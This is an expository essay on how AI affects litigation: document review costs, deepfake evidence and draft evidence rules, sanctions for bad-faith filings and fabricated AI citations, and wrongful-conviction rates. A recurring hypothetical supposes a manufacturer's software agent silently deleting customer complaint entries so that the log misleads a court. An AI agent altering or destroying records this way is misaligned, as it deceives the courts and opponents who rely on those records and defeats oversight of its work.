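A large language model can review documents without a training sample. A lawyer describes the issues in ordinary words, and the model reads each document and gives a decision with reasons. Its accuracy and cost in real cases remain uncertain, because good independent measurements are hard to find and the results for predictive coding do not carry over to a different technology. Curl and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that better models had not yet led to more reliable legal products, since lawyers need time to learn the tools and change how they work.

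Software with a high accuracy score can still miss crucial documents. If it finds 80 percent of the relevant documents in a case where five are crucial, it has about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of the five. The usual check, reading a random sample of the documents the software rejected, gives a good estimate of how much it missed overall but is nearly useless for finding a few damaging emails. If there are 21 such emails among a million rejected documents, a sample of 3,000 has about a 6 percent chance of including one or more. The producing party normally runs the software on its own files, so it chooses the instructions and the threshold for relevance.

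Cheaper review makes a document flood less effective. If software cuts the bakery's $100,000 reading bill by 80 percent, the midpoint of the settlement range recovers from $100,000 to $140,000. The manufacturer could respond by sending five times as many pages, but only if it has that many that plausibly answer the request. That limit may not last, because companies whose AI agents log every step will have far more pages to send.

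Cheap review also encourages larger requests. Curl and colleagues note that proportionality depends partly on cost, so judges may allow broader discovery as each document becomes cheaper to process. Suppose a judge thinks $10,000 is a reasonable amount for the manufacturer to spend on document review. At $1 per document, the bakery can request 10,000 documents. At five cents, it can request 200,000 for the same total cost. Neither side saves money, though the bakery may well learn more from the extra documents.

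Curl and colleagues think something similar happened when documents became electronic. Search got easier, but lawyers used the growing number of files to burden their opponents, and costs stayed high. Lee and Willging's figures support only part of this. Between the 1997 and 2009 surveys, the median cost after inflation rose 12 percent for plaintiffs and hardly changed for defendants. Discovery's median share of the cost, which was 50 percent for both sides in 1997, fell by more than half for plaintiffs and by almost half for defendants. The large increase was in defendants' most expensive cases. If language models follow the same pattern, ordinary litigants will gain some protection from floods, and the biggest cases will grow until they use up the savings.

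None of this helps find a document that the other side never produces. Even the best software could have read all 1.2 million pages Qualcomm produced without finding the emails. It might have noticed the gap, since Qualcomm had produced records from after September 2003 and almost nothing from before. A gap is a reason to ask questions, but it proves little without evidence from elsewhere, such as the mailing list Broadcom had. For the bakery, that evidence might be other customers' copies of the complaints they sent.

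## Whether the rules of evidence keep out manufactured proof

Qualcomm hid evidence from Broadcom. A strategic party can also give the court evidence that it has invented or shaped to suit its case, such as a faked video or testimony from an expert whose method does not work. A trial has four main filters against this: authentication, the hearsay rule, the reliability test for experts and cross-examination.

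### What each filter is meant to catch

Authentication is meant to keep out forgeries. A party that offers a video or document must show that it is what the party claims, but Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept the item as genuine. If the bakery's owner testifies that a video shows her oven on fire, the judge will normally admit it and let the jury decide whether to believe it.

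The hearsay rule is meant to keep out rumor and planted statements. It excludes what someone said outside the courtroom when a party offers the words as proof that they are true, because the jury did not see the speaker questioned about them. But the rule has broad exceptions. A business may use its routine records, and Rule 803(7) lets it use a missing entry to show that something never happened. The manufacturer could therefore offer its complaint log, which contains no thermostat complaints, as proof that no customer made one. To keep the log out, the bakery would have to show that the log is untrustworthy, but the bakery does not know that a software agent has been deleting entries.

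According to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a proposed amendment to the federal rules would let jurors make more use of what a witness said before changing his story. The amendment is due to take effect on December 1, 2026, subject to final approvals. Suppose a repairman told a neighbor that the thermostat had failed, then testifies that it worked. Jurors may now generally use a casual remark like that only as a reason to doubt his testimony. Under the amendment they could also treat it as evidence that the thermostat failed, so a party would gain less by persuading a witness to change his story.

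The reliability test targets experts who present a party's position as science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method before the jury hears the result. A judge asks whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and whether the expert followed standard procedures. Rule 702 requires the testimony to rest on sufficient facts and to apply reliable methods reliably to the case. Many courts had left these questions to the jury, which was one reason for the 2023 amendment, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The amended text states that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

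Cross-examination is supposed to expose whatever gets past the other filters. In Austin and Kovera's "Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence" (2015), mock jurors were better at noticing a serious flaw in an expert's study when the lawyer's questions targeted it. Some earlier experiments had found little or no benefit from cross-examination.

Like the other checks in a lawsuit, these filters mostly depend on an opponent to invoke them. Under Rule 103, a party that does not object in time generally cannot challenge the admission of the evidence on appeal, and judges seldom exclude evidence that nobody has objected to.

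### Forensic methods that courts admitted for decades

The reliability test has its longest record in criminal cases. Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the research behind fingerprints, firearm marks, hair comparison, bite marks, handwriting and other forensic methods. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the resulting report, concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Courts had admitted most of these methods for decades, and the report called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem.

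In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology then asked how often examiners are wrong when they say that two samples match. It looked for studies that tested examiners on samples whose true source was known. DNA analysis passed this test for samples from one person and for simple mixtures. Fingerprint comparison also passed, but its rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 comparisons based on one study, and 1 in 18 based on another. Firearm comparison fell short because the council found only one properly designed study. Bite-mark comparison fell far short, and the council saw little prospect of improving it.

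Most courts kept admitting the evidence, and the Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility. Some judges limited what examiners could say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held 4–3 that an examiner should not have told jurors that bullets came from the defendant's gun. According to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the committee rejected a rule in 2022 that would have set slightly more detailed reliability standards for forensic experts than for other experts.

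*Judging Firearms Evidence*, by Garrett, Tucker and Scurich (2024), reviews a century of rulings and finds that judges became more skeptical mainly after scientists outside the courts published their criticisms, rather than after *Daubert*. The adversarial process had not produced these criticisms in decades of trials, though defense lawyers still had to present them to judges. Most of the examiners sincerely believed in their methods. Rules that let honest error through for so long would probably have trouble keeping out evidence from a party that was deliberately looking for gaps in them.

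The same test has also produced very different results for different parties. In "Navigating Expert Reliability" (2000), D. Michael Risinger compared rulings from the years after *Daubert* and found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's. Resources may explain part of the gap, since civil defendants are often companies that can hire their own scientists, while many criminal defendants have an appointed lawyer with little money for experts. Judges may also be more reluctant to weaken a prosecution than a claim for damages.

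### How a judge noticed a fake witness

A deepfake is a recording or image that AI has created or altered to show something that did not happen. The best-documented American case is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in a California state court. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for summary judgment and submitted videos, photographs and screenshots of messages.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski grew suspicious of two videos of a supposed witness. The speaker was robotic and expressionless, and she found that the mouth did not match the words, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. EDRM, an organization for specialists in electronic evidence, quotes her order, which also mentions a looping video feed. She could compare the videos with another exhibit that seemed to show the same person in a real conversation. The metadata, a record of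 how a device made a file, listed an iPhone 6 Plus. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the judge counted this against the plaintiffs because Apple's AI features need a much newer phone. In July she ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves, and in September she dismissed the case for good.

These fakes were crude enough for the judge to notice without an expert. She also had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and technical skill to investigate them all, according to *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Blakes. The case is good evidence that an alert judge can stop a crude fake, but it provides little evidence about whether judges can detect convincing ones.

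Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey in January 2026 had seen a party challenge a photograph or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that a survey of challenges cannot count the fakes that nobody questioned. He describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government a fabricated recording that led to an indictment, which the government later dropped. The fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination had caught it. Nobody has shown that AI made the recording, but the case got past a grand jury, which hears from the prosecutor and has no defense lawyer to test the evidence.

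### Whether people can tell

Jurors cannot rely much on their eyes and ears to spot deepfakes. "Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes" (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 56 percent of the time across images, audio, video and text, which was not clearly better than guessing. They did slightly better with video (57 percent) and audio (62 percent).

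In "People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones" (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a real recording and its AI clone to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and they recognized AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. The co-founder of Doppel, a company that sells protection against voice-cloning fraud, told CBS News that only 8 percent of people in a test realized an AI was calling them (*AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, 2026). He gave no details of the method, so the university experiments are a better guide. But people in those experiments usually know that some samples are fake, while jurors may have no reason to suspect anything.

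These results may already be too optimistic. At the Advisory Committee's October 2026 meeting in Boston, a Meta product director said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, according to *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, a report by the Mexican broadcaster N+. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that there would be any scientific way to detect AI images in the future. Both have good reason to know because they work on labeling their companies' synthetic media, though Anderson's remark is a prediction.

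Even a juror who learns that a video is fake may not be able to disregard it. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), participants watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when judging the person, even after a warning that the video was fake. Real jurors also hear other evidence and discuss the case, and few deepfake experiments have reproduced those conditions.

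### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

If jurors respond by distrusting every recording, a guilty party can benefit by calling a real one fake. Lawyers call this the "liar's dividend". The danger grows when fakes are rare, because more of the recordings jurors suspect are genuine. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recordings in court are fake, and a juror recognizes 60 percent of the fakes but wrongly suspects 30 percent of the genuine ones. She catches 30 fakes but also suspects 285 genuine recordings, so about nine in ten of her suspicions are wrong.

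Judges seem to handle unsupported claims of fakery well so far. In the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, defendants said that Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun were deepfakes. Blakes reports that the court found they had only raised the "spectre of AI", and that it relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the defendants did when police arrested them. An objection that is just the word "deepfake" will also fail in most federal courtrooms, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026), an article on the judges' survey.

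American courts already have some ways to limit vaguer attacks on evidence, though a judge can't stop jurors from having doubts of their own. Furman cites a 2019 appeal in which a defendant wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In 2021, a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defense because the defense lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

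### Two rules in draft

Proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence that a party admits came from AI. If a forensic expert uses AI to compare two faces, the expert must meet Rule 702's standards for expert testimony. But a technician who only ran the software might present the same result without meeting them. The proposed rule would apply those standards to the AI's output. A revised draft from May 2026 would also require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system works.

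It is unclear how common the problem is. One witness told the committee in January 2026 that he could find no case in which a party had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts may be right, because the draft counts tools such as facial recognition as AI even though they do not generate text or images.

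Rule 707 would not apply to a video whose owner denies using AI, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) points out. Under the committee's separate working draft for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), a party that calls an item an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who says "that's my oven" ordinarily would not be enough then, because an honest witness can be fooled.

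Neither rule was in force in late October 2026. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 it decided to consult technical experts instead of moving ahead, and it kept the deepfake draft in reserve because so few cases had appeared. When it heard the experts on October 15, they struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, and the committee seemed split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The two-step test is a sensible compromise between excluding fakes and discouraging false accusations of fakery, but image generators will have changed a great deal by the time any such rule applies.

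### Whose skill the filters need

Both drafts would leave much of the work to the opponent. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication, which Brinsa summarizes. Most concern a file's history or context, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original or independent evidence that contradicts the recording. If the manufacturer produces a video of a thermostat passing its test, it also holds the original file and the server logs, which the bakery would have to obtain through discovery and pay someone to examine. Rule 707 could also raise costs for the weaker side, because a poor litigant who wanted to use AI evidence would usually need to hire an expert.

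On the present record, how well these rules keep out manufactured proof depends mainly on the opposing party's skill and money. A good judge can only partly make up for a lack of either. Judge Kolakowski stopped a crude fake, but thousands of judges admitted weak forensic methods when defense lawyers couldn't show them what was wrong. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets judges appoint a neutral expert, but they seldom do. Such an expert would help most when neither the judge nor the weaker party can assess the evidence.

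Some protection might need little skill from anyone. A camera could digitally sign a video as it records, and a court could later check whether anyone had altered the file. But Anderson told the committee that each AI company uses its own watermarking system, so there is currently no universal way to verify content. A signature also could not show whether the manufacturer had staged the test in front of the camera. The bakery would still need its own expert to remove the thermostat from the burned oven and test it.

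## Whether sanctions deter bad-faith litigation

The plaintiffs who gave Judge Kolakowski fake videos lost their case. A penalty like that can also protect courts from fakes that no judge would notice, if it deters people from submitting them. This depends on how often and how severely courts punish misconduct.

Let G be what a party gains from misconduct, p the chance that a court sanctions it, and F the penalty. A party that cares only about money has a reason to behave if

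pF > G

Suppose the oven manufacturer owes bakeries $2 million and can put off paying for a year by raising defenses it knows are groundless. If it earns 10 percent on the money, the delay is worth $200,000. If the chance of a sanction is 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make the delay unprofitable. A 5 percent chance of having to pay $20,000 of the bakeries' legal fees would cost the manufacturer only $1,000 on average.

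Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits a sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition" by the offender or others in a similar position. Read literally, that would allow a $4 million penalty here, since nothing smaller would deter the manufacturer. In practice, judges mostly award fees, and they may award only those that resulted directly from the violation. If the bakeries ask for the sanction, the manufacturer gets 21 days to withdraw the defense and pay nothing. It can therefore keep a groundless defense going until somebody challenges it.

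The formula leaves out the lawyer, who has a license and a reputation to protect. A lawyer may refuse to sign a false filing even when the client would profit from it, which is a good reason for the rule to focus on whoever signs.

### Ten years of mandatory sanctions

Rule 11 has changed twice in ways that partly test this reasoning. Before 1983, judges rarely used it. The 1983 version required them to sanction every violation, including a good-faith failure to make a reasonable inquiry. Judges could make the offender pay the other side's fees, so lawyers had a financial reason to accuse each other.

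Critics soon complained of satellite litigation, meaning disputes about sanctions instead of the case itself. They also feared that the rule would discourage lawyers from raising new legal theories, especially in civil rights cases. The New York City Bar Association (2023) quotes Georgene Vairo, who wrote a treatise on the rule, as saying that by 1985 most commentators thought it "had become a tool of abuse".

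The Federal Judicial Center's study of the 1983 rule, Wiggins and Willging's *Rule 11*, supports some of these complaints. In the study, 583 federal trial judges answered a questionnaire sent in late 1989, and four in five thought the rule's overall effect was positive. But half said it made lawyers more hostile to each other, and 38 percent said that at least half of the requests for sanctions were themselves groundless. Only 5 percent thought the rule had held back the development of the law, though judges cannot see the suits that lawyers decide not to file.

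Wiggins and Willging also examined court files in five districts. They estimated that 2 to 3 percent of cases would involve a request or order for Rule 11 sanctions, so satellite litigation affected few cases. The fears about civil rights had some basis, since the rate was 3.6 to 6.9 percent in civil rights cases, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 percent in tort cases. But judges in Arizona and the District of Columbia granted the requests in civil rights cases about as often as in other cases.

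Even this strict version of the rule produced few penalties, and most were small. The five courts imposed 205 sanctions while parties filed about 55,000 cases, or roughly one sanction for every 270 cases, though some requests were still pending. The median fee award ranged from $1,000 in eastern Michigan to $3,776 in the District of Columbia. If a party has a 5 percent chance of being sanctioned, a $3,776 penalty amounts to an expected loss of about $189, which outweighs only smaller gains.

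### What happened when the rule became weaker

Since 1993, judges have been free to excuse a violation, fines have normally gone to the court instead of the opponent, and a 21-day safe harbor has protected anyone who withdraws in time. *Hindsight, Regret, & Safe Harbors* (2004) argues from basic price theory that lawyers should have brought more frivolous suits once these changes made such suits cheaper to bring.

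The surveys show little sign of this. When the Federal Judicial Center asked judges about groundless litigation again in 1995, 40 percent called it at least a moderate problem, up from about a quarter in 1989 (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). But when asked directly about changes since 1993, 68 percent of judges saw none and only 9 percent thought the problem had grown. In the center's next survey, 15 percent reported at least a moderate problem, as did 21 percent of judges appointed before 1992, who had seen both versions of the rule (Rauma and Willging, 2005, *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*).

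Sanctions had meanwhile become less common. Of the longer-serving judges, 45 percent said the safe harbor had reduced Rule 11 activity in their courts, and 5 percent said it had increased. Only 5 percent of all the judges wanted to return to the 1983 version of the rule.

These are judges' impressions, not counts of groundless suits. Rauma and Willging also told judges to leave out cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer, which may explain part of the fall. Still, if mandatory sanctions had been deterring many groundless suits, judges would probably have noticed an increase after sanctions stopped being mandatory.

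Most of the deterrence probably came from prompt rulings on motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment, which judges in the 1989 survey rated as more effective than Rule 11. A prompt ruling reduces G instead of raising F. A lawyer who gets paid only if the client wins has no reason to bring a hopeless suit that a judge will dismiss in three months. Prompt rulings are less effective against a defendant who wants delay, because the defendant profits until the judge rules.

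### When judges go beyond the rules

Judges can also punish misconduct under their inherent power, which they hold because they run a court. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the owner of a Louisiana television station agreed to sell it for $18 million and then changed his mind. He transferred the station's property to a trust run by his sister to put it out of the court's reach, then made false filings and delayed the case. The trial judge ordered him to pay all of the buyer's legal costs, nearly $1 million. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5 to 4, even though much of the misconduct took place outside the courtroom and Rule 11 did not cover it.

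*Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017) then limited such awards. The Haeger family blamed a Goodyear tire for a motor-home accident and settled just before trial. Months later, their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had disclosed tests of the tire in another lawsuit but not in theirs. The trial judge ordered Goodyear to pay $2.7 million, which covered all the family's legal costs since Goodyear's first dishonest answer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award because a judge using ordinary civil procedure may make a party pay only the legal costs that its misconduct caused. A larger award would be a punishment, which requires the protections of a criminal case.

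Limiting a sanction to the opponent's extra costs is fair to a party that has behaved badly once, but it stops courts from multiplying the penalty to account for misconduct they miss, which deterrence requires. If courts catch a company one time in twenty, repaying those costs once leaves it well ahead. Goodyear might never have paid anything if the Haegers' lawyer had missed the article.

An order ending the case is more severe because a party loses more when more is at stake. Judges reserve it for serious misconduct, and they must find bad faith before using their inherent power to make one side pay the other's legal fees. The Second Circuit (2003), the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, also required bad faith for some Rule 11 sanctions that a judge initiates without a request from the opponent, because the lawyer then has no safe harbor period in which to withdraw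 the filing. A careless lawyer may therefore escape sanctions unless the opponent pays to bring a motion.

### Stopping the next lawsuit

People who keep filing hopeless suits often have no money, so a fine means little to them. Courts can instead declare someone a vexatious litigant and require a judge's permission before each new suit. California law allows this for a person who has lost at least five suits in seven years without a lawyer. The order works even on someone indifferent to penalties, because the clerk can refuse the papers. But it comes only after several bad suits, and it applies to a named person, who may get a friend or a new company to file the next one. It can also shut out a poor litigant who finally has a good claim. In the Arizona court that Wiggins and Willging studied, every nonmonetary sanction was against a prisoner without a lawyer.

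Other plaintiffs sue to run up the defendant's legal bills. Suppose a developer sues a neighbor for defamation because she spoke against its building permit. The developer expects to lose, but the neighbor faces a $100,000 legal bill and may stop talking. Lawyers call this a SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation"). Under California's anti-SLAPP law of 1992, the neighbor can file an early motion that normally halts discovery. The developer must then show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, the judge dismisses the suit and must make the developer pay the neighbor's legal fees. The law reduces what the developer can gain and makes the penalty almost certain once the neighbor wins the motion, so it fits the deterrence formula much better than Rule 11.

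Good evidence on whether anti-SLAPP laws reduce the number of SLAPPs is scarce. Court records do not label these suits, and nobody can count the critics who gave in to a threatening letter. Plaintiffs do seem to notice the laws, since some sue in states where the laws are weak. In 2019 Devin Nunes, then a congressman from California, sued Twitter, a California company, in Virginia, where the law was much weaker. But plaintiffs who avoid a strict law this way still sue. Defendants can also exploit these laws. In 2003 California's legislature restricted its own law after finding a "disturbing abuse" of anti-SLAPP motions by companies in ordinary business disputes.

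### Fabricated citations as a test

Courts now also have to deter lawyers from citing cases invented by AI tools. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. They cited at least six cases that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

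The case was widely publicized, but the number of known cases like it grew. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, recalls that he "naively assumed" the publicity would stop other lawyers from doing the same. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. By October 10, 2026, the database had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

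| American cases in the database, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Pro se litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' cases with a recorded fine or fee award | 158 |

The median fine or fee award in the lawyers' cases was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204. Some courts have gone further, and in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months. Others have been lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority, over a dissent, only reminded a lawyer to be careful.

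Pro se litigants make up 59 percent of the American cases but are seldom ordered to pay. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 who had received monetary sanctions by early 2026. This leniency is reasonable when someone trusted a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer. But Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that many of those fined were vexatious litigants, and that the fake citations were often only one reason for the fine.

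### Why the count keeps rising

A growing database of cases does not prove that sanctions have failed. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 1 percent contain a fake citation, and courts catch and record a tenth of those. The database gains 10 cases. The next year lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, half a percent contain a fake citation, and courts catch and record a fifth of those. The database gains 100 cases, even though the share of briefs with a fake citation has halved.

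All three numbers have probably changed. Research reported by The Decoder suggests that many more people now draft court papers with AI. Judges and opposing lawyers know to look for fakes, and publicity encourages people to report them to Charlotin. It is harder to know how often an AI-assisted brief contains a fake. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that free and cheap AI models were probably not inventing fewer legal authorities than before, so any improvement would have to come from people checking the output.

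Better data would help show whether sanctions deter bad-faith litigation. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would remove much of the uncertainty about reporting, but it would still miss undetected fake citations. Courts could estimate how common those are by checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

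Most of the lawyers who cited fake cases seem to have been careless rather than dishonest. Citing a fake case is a poor way to cheat because an opponent with a legal database can discover it in a minute. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

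The deterrence formula still applies to carelessness if G is the time saved by not checking. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 an hour, and an unchecked brief has a 1 percent chance of leading to a sanction. The penalty would have to exceed $90,000, or 30 times the median penalty, to make checking worthwhile. Damage to a career can make up some of the difference. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* recounts that a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 over a brief containing invented quotations.

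Dishonesty often starts after someone finds the mistake. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which led to the $110,204 penalty, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support, and the judge called this a coverup. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had confessed. This is sensible because the threat of a larger penalty for lying gives a careless lawyer a reason to tell the truth.

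*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* shows that the threat of sanctions can fail to deter a lawyer. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in a defense lawyer's brief did not exist. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed another brief that cited an invented case. By then he could hardly have expected the fakes to go unnoticed, so a low chance of detection does not explain his behavior. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,878 to the lawyer who had reported the fakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge said he had given his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

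### Parties with nothing to lose

A fine can't take more than a party owns. If someone with $10,000 stands to gain $200,000, a fine will not deter them, however large it is and even if it is certain to be imposed. Courts can also jail a person who defies an order, refuse new filings, or require a deposit before a suit goes ahead. An AI agent has no license to revoke, no body to jail and usually no property, so courts have to sanction the person or firm behind it.

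Rule 11 requires a human to sign court papers, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over briefs that one of them had written with ChatGPT and the other three had signed without checking. The risk of sanctions gives a signer the same reason to check a draft for falsehoods whether it was written by a junior colleague or a machine.

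Sanctions work less well when checking would not reveal the problem. The oven manufacturer's lawyer did not violate Rule 11 when he denied that there had been thermostat complaints, because he had made a reasonable inquiry and the complaints had been deleted. Making firms liable for their agents' acts, even acts they did not know about, would cover such cases and give firms a reason to keep backup records that the agents cannot alter.

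The company that supplies the AI is another possible target. Bloomberg Law reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. A supplier has money and can reduce errors for millions of users at once. But it cannot check the facts of each user's case, and broad liability might lead it to stop answering legitimate questions, such as a tenant's question about an eviction form.

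Liability also fails if an agent's owner is a shell company with no money. Lawmakers could require owners to post a bond before their agents do business or file suits, but the bond would have to cover the penalty. Deterring a violation that gains $200,000 takes a penalty of $4 million if courts catch one violation in twenty, and $250,000 if they catch four in five. Automated checks could raise detection to four in five fairly cheaply for fake citations, but not for hidden evidence.

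## How many wrong convictions survive trial and appeal

When a party hides evidence and its opponent never finds it, a court may reach the wrong result without anyone knowing. This makes the accuracy of courts very hard to measure, since a researcher who rereads a trial record usually knows no more than the jury did. DNA testing partly solves this problem for criminal cases, because it can check some old verdicts against evidence the jury never had.

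If a hospital keeps a semen sample from a woman who says a stranger raped her, a laboratory may find years later that the semen came from someone other than the man in prison for the rape. That result does not depend on anyone's memory, honesty or skill in court, and it may also reveal who did it. Garrett's *Judging Innocence* examines the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction. In 74 of their cases, the real culprit was eventually identified.

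DNA testing works as a check for few crimes, because the culprit must have left biological material, somebody must have kept it, and the dispute must be about who committed the crime. A test cannot help a man accused of rape who admits having sex with the woman but says she consented. All 200 people in Garrett's study had been convicted of rape or murder, and 141 of the cases were rapes in which nobody died. Davis Vanguard's *DNA Testing Leads to over 600 Exonerations, but Barriers Still Exist* (2026) cites an estimate by the Innocence Project, a group that helps prisoners get tests, that fewer than 10 percent of criminal cases have any DNA evidence. The results also mostly concern trials from before police routinely tested DNA.

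### A famous wrong denominator

In *Kansas v. Marsh*, a 2006 death penalty case, Justice Antonin Scalia quoted a prosecutor's claim that American felony convictions have an error rate of 0.027 percent. The prosecutor, Joshua Marquis, started with the 340 exonerations that Gross et al. had found for the years 1989 to 2003. To be generous, he assumed that there were really 4,000 innocent prisoners, then divided by the 15 million felony convictions of the same period:

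4,000 / 15,000,000 = 0.027%

Nearly all the known exonerations were for murder and rape, but the 15 million convictions also included car theft, drug possession and tax evasion. About 95 percent of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, which courts seldom review. Marquis's calculation therefore treats millions of unchecked convictions as if someone had checked them and found almost no mistakes. Multiplying the exonerations by about 12 does not solve this, because he had no evidence that the hidden errors were 12 times as numerous as the known ones rather than 500 times.

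Death sentences are a better denominator because lawyers and judges scrutinize them far more closely. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 had been exonerated by the end of that period. That is 1.6 percent, nearly 60 times Scalia's figure, and it doesn't include undiscovered errors.

Some defenders of the system have since calculated that 0.016 to 0.062 percent of all convictions are wrongful. They combined estimates of how often trials produce wrongful convictions, what share of wrongful convictions come from guilty pleas instead of trials, and how many cases end in pleas. The result is no more reliable than the estimated share from pleas, which is the hardest to check.

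### Estimates for particular crimes

Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) argue in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that even the 1.6 percent figure is too low. More than a third of the people in their data had left death row for a prison sentence, usually life. Once these people no longer faced execution, lawyers and judges gave their cases far less attention, and the exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of its former level.

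Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose 1,000 people arrive on death row, and courts exonerate 10 of them, or 1 percent, in the first ten years. Another 490 then have their sentences reduced to life. Courts exonerate 10 of the remaining 500, or 2 percent, in the next ten years. A simple count gives 20 exonerations in 1,000 cases, or 2 percent. Survival analysis assumes that the people who left would have had the same chance of exoneration as those who stayed, so the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 percent. On the real data, the method gives 4.1 percent after 21 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

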